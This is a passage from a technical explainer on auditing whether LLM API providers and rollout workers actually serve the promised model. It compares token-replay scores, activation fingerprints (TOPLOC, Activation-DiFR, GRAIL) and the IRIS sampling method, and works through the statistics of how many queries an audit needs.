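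The headline result is an AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights within 300 tokens. This is the ordinary AUC, which can be high even for a test that flags too many honest providers. Karvonen and colleagues also computed a stricter AUC from only those thresholds with a false-positive rate below 1%, where 0.5 is again chance. The stricter results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, are:

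| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | FP8 KV cache | Temperature of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

An auditor who must avoid false accusations should therefore plan on closer to 1,000 tokens than 300 to detect 4-bit weights in this model. For the two smaller models, Karvonen and colleagues needed 100 to 500 tokens to detect 4-bit weights or a wrong seed, and typically 1,000 to 5,000 for an FP8 cache. They say the score also detects 8-bit weights, which most of the text-based tests miss, within a few thousand tokens, or fewer than ten 512-token answers. Activation-DiFR, their test of internal activations, needs only a handful of tokens, but the provider has to send extra data.

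Retuning the temperature doesn't defeat Token-DiFR, because it adds a second departure from the specification without undoing the first. Lowering the temperature of the 4-bit Llama model to 0.89 raised its 99th-percentile score from 1.04 to 1.23.

### Small temperature changes

The temperature column in the table never rises above chance. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a shift from 1.0 to 1.1 produces smaller margins than honest differences between GPUs do. Suppose the reference model picks token $b$ and a provider running at 1.1 picks token $a$. The provider's choice means that $\ell_a + 1.1 z_a$ is at least $\ell_b + 1.1 z_b$, and rearranging this gives

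$$(\ell_b + z_b) - (\ell_a + z_a) \le 0.1\,(z_a - z_b).$$

The score is therefore at most a tenth of the difference between two noise values, so it rarely exceeds a few tenths. In Karvonen and colleagues' data, one token in 1,000 scored above 0.21 at the wrong temperature, compared with above 4.02 on an honest A100. Once the honest pool includes the A100, its higher scores hide the temperature change.

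Cross-entropy can detect a higher temperature, which always favours less likely tokens and so raises the average. Rounding differences make some chosen tokens more likely and others less likely, so their effects mostly cancel. All five honest setups of Qwen3-30B-A3B, including the A100, had an average cross-entropy of 0.27, and a higher temperature raised it to 0.29. With 10,000 tokens, the random error in the average is only about 0.006.

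Rare faults cause a similar problem. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug that for weeks prevented Anthropic's service from sampling the most likely tokens. They simulated a milder bug in which the software ignored the logits on 1% of tokens and chose at random between the top two candidates. The average Token-DiFR score detected this in Llama but not in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Setting all but the highest 0.01% of scores to zero before averaging gave an AUC of 1.0 with 10,000 tokens. The researchers suggest using several such scores together, since they can all be computed from the same prefill pass.

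### Weights, samplers and speculative decoding

Replaying requires the model's weights, so for a closed model only the developer, or someone the developer trusts, can do it. The reference must also run at the promised precision. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* tested models that an attacker had altered to behave normally at full precision and maliciously once quantized. With a full-precision reference, Token-DiFR flagged both the altered models and honest 4-bit copies. Calibrating on an honest copy at the served precision removed the false positives, and the test still flagged every altered model.

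For ordinary traffic, the auditor also needs the seed and the provider's exact sampling code. vLLM already accepts a seed with each request, and its code is public. A provider with private sampling code would have to share it or offer a standard sampling mode. Karvonen and colleagues point out that if the provider logs its requests and seeds, an auditor can verify any logged request later. The provider then can't know in advance which answers an auditor will replay.

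Some software, including Ollama and Hugging Face's, picks each token by comparing a running total of the probabilities with one random number $u$ instead of using Gumbel noise. Rinberg and colleagues score a returned token by the probability that a small error would have led to it. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and $u$ is 0.59, so the first token is correct. If the typical error is 0.01, there is a 16% chance that it would push $u$ past 0.6 and select the second token. The third token would require an error of more than 0.3, so returning it is strong evidence of a fault.

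Speculative decoding is harder to verify, and Karvonen and colleagues have not tested their method on it. A small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which often makes generation two to three times as fast. The large model accepts or replaces a proposed token in a way that preserves its own probabilities exactly, but a given seed may produce a different token than it would have without the draft model. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024) notes that updating the draft model changes the output even when the seed is fixed. An auditor who replayed such answers with the standard score could therefore flag an honest provider.

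Karvonen and colleagues outline a solution in which the provider records whether each token was an accepted proposal, a replacement for a rejected one, or the extra token sampled after a whole set of proposals was accepted. The auditor then replays the text through both the draft model and the promised model and applies the matching rule to each token. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* describes a version of speculative decoding in which the output for a given seed doesn't depend on the draft model. If providers adopted it, the auditor would probably need only the promised model.

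### Spot checks at temperature zero

A customer can avoid the seed problem by requesting a temperature of zero. The noise term then disappears, and the Token-DiFR score is the gap between the reference model's top logit and its logit for the returned token. This works today on any open-weight model whose provider honours the setting.

Karvonen and colleagues used this method in their November 2025 audit of five public Llama 3.1 8B services. They sent each service 2,000 prompts and replayed about 500,000 tokens of its output. For comparison, they ran their own copies in BF16, with FP8 weights, with an FP8 cache and with 4-bit weights. Groq scored between the BF16 and FP8-cache copies, and SiliconFlow, which advertised FP8 weights, scored close to the copy with FP8 weights. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the BF16 reference, though the older chat template probably explains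 much of the gap for Cerebras and DeepInfra. Cross-entropy gave similar results, and a provider can't easily manipulate it here because greedy sampling has no temperature to adjust.

Speculative decoding should matter less at temperature zero, where the output is always the large model's top token. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) compared greedy answers with and without it on five prompts and found identical tokens each time. But on one type of hardware, processing five tokens together instead of one at a time moved the logits by up to about 0.1, enough to change the top token in a near-tie. These changes barely affect the Token-DiFR score, because it gives a near-tie a score close to zero.

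A check at temperature zero covers only requests at temperature zero. A provider could run the promised model for those and a cheaper one for everything else, and most customers use higher temperatures. The provider may also ignore the requested temperature. *API-TAIL* sent 20 prompts to each of 36 endpoints at temperatures of 0 and 1, and found that the change had no effect on six of them. If such an endpoint samples at random, it will fail the check even with the right weights, so the auditor should first compare its outputs at the two temperatures.

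## Checking fingerprints of internal activations

In replay tests by Karvonen and colleagues, 4-bit copies picked the same token as the original about 12 times out of 13, and those matching tokens gave no evidence of quantization. The activations differ even where the tokens match, so an auditor who can see the activations gets some evidence from every token instead of from about one in thirteen. For example, suppose the original model gives two candidate tokens logits of 5.0 and 2.0, and a quantized copy gives them 4.8 and 2.3. At a temperature of zero, both models return the first token, but their logits differ, and so do the activations that produced them.

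The provider therefore sends an activation fingerprint with the text, and the auditor recomputes it by prefill. An ordinary hash won't work because even the smallest rounding difference changes the whole hash. The fingerprint has to compress the activations while keeping small differences small. The two parties don't need to share a sampling seed, but the provider must modify its software to record the fingerprints.

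### TOPLOC

Ong and colleagues' method, TOPLOC, summarizes the last hidden state in five steps:

1. **Collect.** The provider gathers the last hidden states of 32 new tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, these contain 131,072 numbers and take up 262,144 bytes.
2. **Select.** It keeps the 128 numbers with the largest absolute values. Ong and colleagues found that large activations vary relatively little between honest setups.
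3. **Encode.** It finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, where each point pairs a number's position with its value.
4. **Send.** It sends the polynomial's 128 coefficients and one extra number, at two bytes each. The total is 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token.
5. **Compare.** The auditor finds the 128 largest activations in its own prefill pass, evaluates the polynomial at their positions, and compares the results with its own values.

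The polynomial saves the provider from sending the positions. If the provider kept only the two largest activations, the polynomial would be a straight line. For example, if they are at positions 2 and 5, and their bits, read as whole numbers, are 7 and 13, the line is $y = 3 + 2x$, so the provider sends 3 and 2. An auditor whose largest activations are also at positions 2 and 5 gets 7 and 13. An auditor whose second-largest activation is at position 6 instead gets 15 there, which is unrelated to the activation at that position. The real scheme uses 128 points and arithmetic modulo a prime number, so every coefficient is a whole number that fits in two bytes.

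Some positions are too large for two bytes. The provider therefore chooses a divisor that gives all 128 positions different remainders, and keeps only the remainders. The extra number in the message is this divisor.

The auditor then compares the exponent and mantissa of each pair of values. Mismatched exponents usually mean the values are unrelated. When the exponents match, the auditor counts how many steps apart the mantissas are. In BF16, for example, 20 and 20.25 differ by two steps of 1/8. The auditor rejects the block if too many exponents differ, or if the mean or median mantissa error is too high.

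An honest provider will have some exponent mismatches. For example, 31.875 and 32 are neighbouring values in BF16 but have different exponents. Two activations of nearly equal size can also swap places at the edge of the top 128, and the polynomial then gives a meaningless value for the one the provider left out. A different model fails the check by a wide margin because its largest activations are mostly in other positions.

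### Activation-DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues use all of a token's activations instead of only the largest. In their method, Activation-DiFR, the provider and the auditor generate the same random matrix $P$ from a shared seed, which is separate from the one used for sampling. The matrix has one column for each of the $D$ activations but only $k$ rows, often 8 or 32, and the rows are at right angles to one another. If the provider's activations are $a$ and the auditor's are $\hat a$, then

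$$f = Pa, \qquad \hat f = P\hat a, \qquad d = \lVert f - \hat f \rVert_2.$$

The provider sends $f$, which has $k$ numbers. The auditor computes $\hat f$ and the distance $d$, averages $d$ over several tokens, and flags the provider if the average is too high.

Suppose a token has four activations and the rows of $P$ are (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, −½, ½, −½). If the provider's activations are (4, 1, −2, 3), it sends (3, −1). If the auditor's are (4.2, 1, −2.2, 3.2), it computes (3.1, −1.1), and the distance between the two results is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.1^2}$, or about 0.14.

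Each number in the fingerprint is a weighted sum of all the activations, so a change to any activation can affect it. The projection shrinks the differences between honest runs and the differences caused by cheating by about the same factor, because random projections approximately preserve the relative distances between points (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma). A larger $k$ makes the approximation more accurate but the fingerprint longer.

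The table gives the stricter AUC (false-positive rates below 1%) for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model with the most honest variation.

| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | FP8 KV cache |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the same model, Token-DiFR needed about 1,000 tokens to reach 1.00 for 4-bit weights and 10,000 for an FP8 cache. Karvonen and colleagues' main result for Activation-DiFR is an ordinary AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights with two tokens, and the stricter AUC is nearly as high. The table has no column for 8-bit weights, but they affected Token-DiFR scores slightly less than the FP8 cache did, so detecting them would probably take at least as many tokens.

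Activation fingerprints need so few tokens that an auditor can judge each answer separately, and can usually tell which answer in a mixed batch came from the substitute. For Token-DiFR, by contrast, Karvonen and colleagues recommend batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, which is 10 to 20 answers of 500 tokens each.

### Whether TOPLOC detects quantization

Published claims about TOPLOC and quantization appear to conflict. Ong and colleagues report that TOPLOC detected changes to the model, prompt or precision with 100% accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues write that its thresholds fail to detect minor deviations such as quantization. Yet in their experiments, a detector that used TOPLOC's data found 4-bit weights after a few tokens.

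The 100% figure for precision comes from distinguishing 32-bit floating-point numbers from BF16, which is much easier than detecting an 8-bit copy. A 32-bit number has 23 fraction bits and BF16 has 7, so BF16's steps are 65,536 times as coarse. Honest 32-bit machines differ by so little that BF16 rounding stands out. If the provider promised BF16, honest machines already differ by BF16 rounding errors, and FP8, with 3 fraction bits, has steps only 16 times as coarse as BF16's. Ong and colleagues describe the margin for detecting FP8 as small.

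The other two claims are about different ways to use the same data. TOPLOC applies the same thresholds to all models at a given precision, so the thresholds must be loose enough for the model whose honest copies vary most. Suppose the limit on the average mantissa error is 10 steps. If honest copies of some model average 3 steps and a 4-bit copy averages 7, both pass. A limit of 5 would separate them, but it might reject honest copies of another model.

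Karvonen and colleagues instead averaged the errors over a batch of tokens and trained a simple classifier for each model, in effect choosing a separate threshold for each. With this change, they could detect both 4-bit weights and an FP8 cache from TOPLOC's data. The fingerprint therefore contains enough information to detect quantization, but the fixed thresholds don't make use of it.

The better detection rates depend on calibration. The researchers trained each classifier on examples of the fault it later had to detect, and on honest data from the same GPUs and software as the test data. An auditor who encounters an unfamiliar GPU or a new kind of quantization may get worse results. Fixed thresholds are easier to apply to a new model, but passing them is only weak evidence that the provider did not quantize it.

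### How many bytes a fingerprint needs

A provider can shrink fingerprints by sending fewer numbers per token or by covering only some of the tokens. Karvonen and colleagues varied both for blocks of 32 tokens, from one number for one token up to 64 numbers for every token. They counted each number as one byte and found the smallest fingerprint that could detect an FP8 cache at a given strict AUC. The auditor always used an H200 GPU. The table gives bytes per token, averaged over all 32 tokens, with Activation-DiFR first and TOPLOC second.

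| Strict AUC | Llama 3.1 8B, provider on H200 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, provider on H200 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, provider on A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.13 / 0.22 | 0.16 / 0.31 | 1.4 / 7.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.22 / 0.41 | 0.22 / 0.44 | 2.0 / 14.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.31 / 0.63 | 0.28 / 0.56 | 7.3 / 32 |
| 0.9999 | 0.38 / 0.75 | 0.38 / 0.75 | 30 / 54 |

Activation-DiFR needs fewer bytes than TOPLOC in all three settings, with savings of 43% to 86%. Karvonen and colleagues report savings of 25% to 75% across all their comparisons. One likely reason is that Activation-DiFR's random projection uses all the activations, while TOPLOC keeps the largest ones, which rounding affects least.

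The type of GPU affects the required fingerprint size more than the choice of method does. To reach a strict AUC of 0.99 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, Activation-DiFR needs 9 times as many bytes when the provider uses an A100 instead of an H200, and TOPLOC needs 33 times as many. The difference between the two GPUs hides much of the effect of the FP8 cache, so the auditor needs more data to detect it. A trainer who can require workers to use the same type of GPU as the auditor can therefore use much smaller fingerprints.

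These figures are more useful for comparing the methods than for predicting how much data a real system would send. Standard TOPLOC uses two bytes for each value and always sends about 8 bytes per token. The comparison also covers only the FP8 cache. Detecting 4-bit weights should require fewer bytes because they are easier to detect.

### The GRAIL sketch

GRAIL, a protocol for checking rollout workers, reduces each token's hidden state to a single number. Templar Research's *grail-v0*, which describes a decentralized training network built on the protocol, gives the procedure:

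1. **Select.** The worker takes the 32 activations with the largest absolute values in the token's hidden state.
2. **Round.** It assigns each one to a bucket numbered from −15 to 15. The buckets follow a logarithmic scale, so they are narrow for small activations and wide for large ones.
3. **Combine.** It multiplies each bucket number $q_i$ by a random whole number $r_i$ between −127 and 127 and adds up the products. The worker and the auditor get the same $r_i$ from a public source of randomness.
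4. **Compare.** The auditor recomputes the sum, called a sketch, at 16 positions in the rollout and accepts each one if it is close enough to the worker's. The tolerance starts at 50 and grows for later tokens, where rounding errors have had longer to build up.

According to one-covenant's *grail*, the project's code repository, the sketch is a remainder modulo the prime number 2,147,483,647:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{32} r_i q_i \bmod 2{,}147{,}483{,}647.$$

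It fits in 4 bytes, half of what TOPLOC needs per token.

Suppose a sketch uses three activations instead of 32, with bucket numbers 12, −7 and 3 and random multipliers 50, −20 and 101. The sketch is 600 + 140 + 303, or 1,043. If rounding puts the second activation in bucket −8 on the auditor's machine, the auditor gets 1,063, and the difference of 20 is within the tolerance. If the third activation had moved by one bucket instead, the difference would have been 101, and the auditor would have rejected the sketch.

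The logarithmic scale makes such moves less common among the largest activations, where the buckets are widest. Templar Research argues that without a logarithmic scale, a few extreme values would use up most of the buckets' range and leave too little detail for the rest.

### What 148 bits of security means

Templar Research calculates that a forged proof has a negligible chance of passing. The largest possible sketch is 32 × 15 × 127, or 60,960, and the smallest is −60,960, so there are 121,921 possible values. With a tolerance of 100, the auditor accepts 201 of them. If the forger has to guess at all 16 positions, the probability of passing is

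$$\left(\frac{201}{121{,}921}\right)^{16} \approx 2^{-148}.$$

This is as unlikely as guessing a random 148-bit password on the first try. Templar Research compares it with the 128-bit standard common in cryptography.

The calculation wrongly assumes that all 121,921 values are equally likely. The 32 products have random signs and mostly cancel out, so sketches cluster around zero. If the multipliers are spread evenly over their range, the standard deviation of the sketch is at most about 6,250. A forger who always answers zero is then within 100 of the right value more than 1% of the time, instead of 0.16%. Over 16 positions, that gives at most about 100 bits of security, which is below the 128-bit standard but still far too much to beat by guessing.

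Neither figure applies to a worker who runs a quantized copy of the promised model and computes the sketches from the copy's activations. This worker doesn't have to guess, because most of those activations are close to the promised model's. If all 32 bucket numbers stay the same, the sketch is identical to the promised model's, so the probability of passing depends on how often quantization moves an activation into another bucket.

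Suppose it moves one activation by one bucket. The sketch then changes by that activation's multiplier, which is between −100 and 100 about 79% of the time. With a tolerance of 100, the worker would pass about 2% of the time if this happened at all 16 positions, and 84% of the time if each position had only a 5% chance of such a change. An auditor who checked many rollouts would still catch the second worker eventually, but the protection on a single rollout would be far less than 148 bits.

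Templar Research reports no test of the sketch on a quantized copy, and no one else appears to have published one. It reports that honest workers almost never fail the check, which suggests that differences between honest machines rarely move activations into other buckets by enough to matter. This doesn't show how often 4-bit or 8-bit weights would do so. Karvonen and colleagues found with Activation-DiFR that 4-bit weights produce activations clearly different from the original's, so a sketch could plausibly detect them. However, GRAIL rounds the activations before comparing them, which may remove much of that difference.

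A tester could easily run the missing experiment by computing sketches for the same rollouts with the BF16 model on several types of GPU, then with 8-bit and 4-bit copies, and comparing how often each one failed. one-covenant now lists a minimum of 32 checked positions instead of 16. By Templar Research's method, this would double the 148 bits to 296 if the other settings stayed the same. It would also make a quantized copy more likely to fail, but in the 5% example above the worker would still pass 71% of the time.

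### Matching activations do not prove sampling

All three methods test whether a text and its activations match, but they can't show that the promised model chose the text. The activations at a given position depend on the tokens up to that point, not on how those tokens were chosen. A provider could write "The capital of France is Berlin" by hand, run it through the promised model and send a perfect fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues therefore describe such fingerprints as proof of "reconstructability" rather than "generation authenticity".

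Their experiments show the same limit. When the provider used the wrong seed or a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, Activation-DiFR's strict AUC stayed at 0.51 however many tokens they checked. Neither fault changes how the model processes a finished text, so the fingerprints can't reveal it. The ordinary AUC was still between 0.85 and 0.88, probably because the honest data came from several hardware setups and the faulty data from only one. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a classifier can learn to recognize the hardware instead of the fault.

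In the setup that one-covenant describes, GRAIL's own software generates the rollout with vLLM on one GPU and computes the sketches on another, using a copy of the model that runs on Hugging Face's software. This makes the sketches easier to reproduce, because workers and auditors share the code that computes the proof. But the sketches then come from a different copy of the model than the text does. If a worker quantized only the vLLM copy to 4 bits, the sketches would still match. A worker could even generate the text with a much smaller model, as long as it ran the promised model over the result.

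A provider can still save processing time by generating text with a cheaper model and then computing the fingerprint with the promised one. It needs enough memory for the promised model, but it can process the finished text in a single prefill pass, which Karvonen and colleagues estimate is several times as fast as decode. They therefore overstate the protection when they argue that the provider gains nothing because a valid fingerprint requires a forward pass through the correct model and so costs as much as honest work.

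The auditor needs a second test to check how the provider chose the tokens. Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining Activation-DiFR with Token-DiFR, and the auditor can compute both scores from the same prefill pass. Without a shared seed, the auditor can use cross-entropy instead, but a substitute that writes similar enough text may pass.

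## Working out how many samples are needed

The methods in the last four sections need anything from a few tokens to tens of thousands of questions. The number depends on how far the substitute's outputs are from the promised model's, how much honest outputs vary, what share of requests the provider substitutes, and how often the auditor is willing to be wrong. For a test that averages a score over $n$ independent samples, a standard formula combines them:

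$$n \approx \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the gap between the honest average and the suspect average, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single score. The two $z$ values come from the normal distribution and set the rates of false positives and missed substitutions. Each is 1.64 for an error rate of 5% and 2.33 for 1%.

Karvonen and colleagues measured cross-entropy on Llama 3.1 8B. Honest setups averaged 0.50 to 0.51 per token and 4-bit weights averaged 0.56, with a standard deviation of about 0.93. If every honest machine averaged 0.50, the gap would be 0.06, and an auditor would need about 2,600 tokens to keep the false positive and false negative rates at 5% each. But some honest setups average 0.51, so to avoid accusing them the auditor has to work with a gap of 0.05, which takes 3,700 tokens. An FP8 cache averages 0.53, so the gap is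 only 0.02 and the test needs 23,000 tokens. If the provider uses the 4-bit copy on only 10% of requests, the gap shrinks to 0.005 and the test needs 370,000 tokens.

Lower error rates are cheap by comparison. Reducing both from 5% to 1% only doubles the number of tokens.

### Why errors fall exponentially

Suppose the promised model answers a coin-flip prompt with "heads" half the time, and a substitute does so 80% of the time. The best possible test compares how probable the whole batch of answers is under each model. Its two error rates add up to at most $C^n$, where

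$$C = \sum_y \sqrt{P(y)R(y)} = \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.8} + \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 0.949.$$

$P(y)$ and $R(y)$ are the probabilities of answer $y$ under the promised model and the substitute. The probability of a batch of independent answers is the product of their probabilities, so each new answer multiplies the limit on the error by $C$, which is 0.949 here. The limit is 0.07 after 50 answers and 0.005 after 100. If the two models are almost the same, $C$ is just below 1 and the error falls very slowly. If they are identical, $C$ is 1 and collecting more answers does not reduce the error.

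Chauvin and colleagues also prove a limit on how fast the error can fall. They consider a border input, on which two tokens tie before a change to the model and only one of them appears afterwards. With $n$ answers from before the change and $n$ from after, the two error rates of any test add up to at least $1/2^{n+1}$, or 1/16 when $n = 3$. Adding prompts can help more than repeating the same one. In their experiments, five prompts sampled ten times each worked better than one prompt sampled 50 times.

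### Tokens count for less than answers

The exponential rule requires independent samples, and the tokens within an answer are not independent. If a model starts an answer with an unusual word, the words that follow depend on it. The standard correction for clustered samples gives the number of independent tokens that $m$ answers of $L$ tokens are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mL}{1 + (L-1)\rho},$$

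where $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores of two tokens in the same answer. With a correlation of only 0.01, ten answers of 500 tokens are worth about 830 independent tokens, while 100 answers of 50 tokens are worth about 3,400. Both contain 5,000 tokens.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, tested the effects of longer answers and of more answers. They prompted three sizes of Qwen3 for random strings of 16 to 256 symbols and tried to identify the model's size from a single string. Accuracy varied between 83% and 100%, with no upward trend as the strings grew longer. In a separate test with six sizes, accuracy rose steadily from 62% with one answer to 95% with 48.

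The token counts that Karvonen and colleagues report are for batches of tokens drawn at random from a large pool, so a batch of 300 tokens could contain pieces of hundreds of answers. A single 300-token answer probably provides less evidence, so an auditor should spread a given number of tokens over as many answers as possible.

When a provider mixes models, the number of answers matters even more, because all the tokens in an answer usually come from the same model. If the provider answers 10% of requests with a substitute model, the auditor needs 29 answers for a 95% chance of getting at least one from the substitute, however long the answers are.

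### The mixing model

If a provider substitutes on a random fraction $e$ of requests, its answers follow the distribution

$$Q = (1-e)P + eR,$$

where $P$ is the promised model's distribution and $R$ is the substitute's. As $e$ falls, $Q$ approaches $P$ and becomes harder to distinguish from it. Cai and colleagues mixed 8-bit answers into the output of two Llama models with 70 billion parameters. When the 8-bit share was 20%, Model Equality Testing flagged the mixture in about 5% of trials, the same rate as for an honest provider.

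As in *API-TAIL*, the auditor can count answers that look atypical of the promised model instead of averaging a score. Suppose a fraction $h$ of honest answers and a fraction $q$ of the substitute's answers look atypical. The provider's rate is then

$$p = (1-e)h + eq.$$

If honest answers never look atypical, one atypical answer proves substitution. With $e = 0.1$ and $q = 0.3$, each answer then has an $eq$ = 3% chance of looking atypical. The chance of finding no atypical answers among $n$ is $0.97^n$, so a 95% chance of detection takes about $\ln(20)/0.03$, or 100 queries.

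If 5% of honest answers look atypical, the provider's rate is 7.5% and the honest rate is 5%. The auditor now has to tell two similar rates apart, which takes

$$n \approx \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{h(1-h)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-h}\right)^2$$

queries. For 5% errors of both kinds, this is about 1,000. An honest provider would return about 50 atypical answers and the dishonest one about 75, so the auditor would set the threshold near 61.

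The difference grows as the provider cheats less often:

| Share substituted | Queries if honest answers never look atypical | Queries if 5% of them do |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33 | 145 |
| 10% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 200 | 3,700 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 84,000 |

Halving the share doubles the number of queries in the middle column and, when the share is small, nearly quadruples the number in the last column.

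An auditor can move toward the middle column by using a stricter definition of "atypical", as long as some of the substitute's answers still meet it. But the auditor then needs a lot of calibration data to show that honest answers almost never meet it. If none of $N$ honest answers look atypical, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/N$. To run 100 queries with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, the auditor must show that the rate is below 0.05%, which requires about 6,000 honest answers, none of them atypical. Zhang and colleagues calculate that 1,000 such answers support an audit of at most 16 queries, and 10,000 support 166. The auditor can collect this data once, from a trusted copy, and reuse it for every provider of the model.

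### IRIS

Zhang and colleagues' method, IRIS, chooses the number of queries before the audit starts. It needs only text from the API. Like Bruckner's one-word questions, its prompts request something random, such as a coin flip, a number from 1 to 100, 16 random bits or eight random digits. The procedure for detecting mixing is:

1. **Collect labelled answers.** The auditor sends the prompts to a trusted endpoint for the promised model and to a library of likely substitutes.
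2. **Train a classifier.** Each answer becomes a list of 179 numbers, such as how often each symbol appears and how long the runs of repeated symbols are. A random forest (a vote among 300 decision trees) estimates the probability that the promised model wrote the answer. The lower the probability, the more atypical the answer.
3. **Plan the audit.** On held-out answers, the auditor measures $h$ and $q$ at several thresholds. For each prompt and threshold, the auditor calculates how many queries it takes to detect the chosen share of substitution, then picks the cheapest combination.
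4. **Fix the plan and run it.** The auditor sends the chosen prompt to the suspect provider exactly that many times and counts the atypical answers.

To detect a provider that substitutes on every request, IRIS averages the scores instead of counting atypical answers. A pilot on the labelled answers uses batches of one to four answers and measures how often an honest batch looks more suspicious than a substitute's batch. The auditor then fits an exponential trend to these error rates and extends it to larger batches. If the error rates are 20%, 10%, 5% and 2.5%, each extra answer halves the error, and getting below 1% takes six answers. IRIS uses a cautious estimate of the slope because extending the trend tends to underestimate the error.

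In 224 checks on six sizes of Qwen3, these predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, and 68% were within a factor of two. The pilot also shows which pairs of models need more queries. With an average of about nine queries per pair, IRIS's allocation reached an AUC of 0.99 on 87% of pairs, compared with 73% when every pair got the same number.

The count of atypical answers also gives an estimate of the substituted fraction. If a share $f$ of the provider's answers looks atypical, then

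$$\hat e = \frac{f-h}{q-h}.$$

With $h$ = 5% and $q$ = 30%, finding 10 atypical answers out of 80 gives an estimate that 30% of the answers came from the substitute. If the substitute isn't in the library, the auditor doesn't know $q$, but setting it to 1 gives a lower bound on that share, which here is 8%.

### Results at 30% mixing

Zhang and colleagues collected answers from 17 models on OpenRouter and mixed them to simulate dishonest providers. This gave 272 combinations of promised model and substitute. They set aside 54 combinations in which the substitute's answers too rarely looked atypical. On the other 218, audits of 80 queries had these results:

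| Share substituted | Average power | Average estimate of the share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% (false positives) | 3% |
| 10% | 30% | 10% |
| 20% | 67% | 20% |
| 30% | 85% | 30% |
| 50% | 96% | 50% |

The estimate for a single combination was typically off by about four percentage points. Removing the substitute from the library lowered power at 30% mixing only to 78%, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the substitute in advance.

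The 85% figure overstates what a customer can expect. Many of the 54 excluded combinations pair closely related models, such as two sizes of Qwen3, or GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini, and a cheaper related model is an obvious choice for a provider that wants to go unnoticed. IRIS detected 30% mixing with at least 95% power in about half of all 272 combinations.

Although the average false-positive rate was low, the rate was above 5% for about 8% of the 218 combinations and reached 56% for one. A more careful statistical test reduced the worst rate to 39% but also reduced the average power to 78%.

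The planned number of queries is only an estimate. In another experiment, the researchers planned for 90% power at 30% mixing, which required an average of 112 queries by their estimate. The audits averaged 73% power, and only 18% of the combinations reached 90%. Each plan was based on about 33 calibration answers, too few to measure $h$ and $q$ accurately. An auditor who uses IRIS should collect far more calibration answers or treat the planned number of queries as a minimum.

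The calculation also assumes that the provider decides at random whether to substitute on each request. A provider that substitutes only when it is busy will do so in bursts. Zhang and colleagues simulated this for GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, with 30% mixing and 80 queries. Power was 100% with independent requests, 97% with bursts of about four requests and 77% with bursts of about 16. Spreading the queries over several days would make them more independent.

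By design, IRIS mostly ignores small changes in temperature. With 80 queries, it flagged 8% of endpoints that ran the right model at a neighbouring temperature and 78% of those that ran a different model.

### 4-bit against 16-bit weights

The researchers also tested whether IRIS can detect 4-bit copies of three small Qwen3 models, using 100 answers from each version. They used the prompt for 16 random bits, and the classifier ignored the answers' length and formatting. The table gives the number of queries needed when the provider uses the 4-bit copy for 10% of requests. The third column uses IRIS's formula for 95% detection, which assumes that honest answers never look atypical. The last column assumes that 5% of them do, which is roughly the limit the researchers set, and allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a substitution.

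| Model | 4-bit answers that look atypical | Queries by IRIS's formula | Queries if 5% of honest answers look atypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 35% | 86 | 720 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 74% | 41 | 170 |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 30 | 100 |

In a control, two separate runs of the 16-bit 0.6B model differed on at most 3% of answers, so the true numbers for that model probably lie between the last two columns. The prompt also matters. When it asked for a single number from 1 to 100, the test could not detect the 4-bit copy of the 0.6B model.

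Zhang and colleagues suggest that quantization becomes easier to detect as models grow, because larger models produce more distinctive outputs. Their results on three small models from one family are weak evidence for this. They also ran a simple text classifier on the answers that Gao and colleagues published. It separated 4-bit and 8-bit copies of Llama 3 70B from the 16-bit original almost perfectly, but did no better than chance on the 8B model. However, the stronger classifiers that Cai and colleagues trained did no better than chance even on a 70B Llama model. Until someone repeats the random-string test on large models and with 8-bit weights, an auditor should run a pilot before relying on it.

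### Spot checks on rollout workers

When a trainer can judge each rollout separately, for example with an activation fingerprint, the calculation is simpler. Suppose a worker cheats on 10% of its rollouts, and a check catches a cheated rollout 90% of the time. Each randomly chosen check then has a 9% chance of exposing the worker, and the chance that $n$ checks all fail to do so is $0.91^n$. For 95% detection,

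$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.91} \approx 32.$$

The trainer needs the same number of checks whether the worker has submitted a thousand rollouts or a million. If the worker cheats on 1% of them, the trainer needs 332 checks.

False alarms add up in the same way. If a check wrongly flags 1% of honest rollouts, 32 checks will flag 28% of honest workers at least once. To keep that below 5%, each check's false-positive rate must be below 0.16%. If the test can't reach that rate, the trainer should require several failed checks before acting, and run more checks to compensate.

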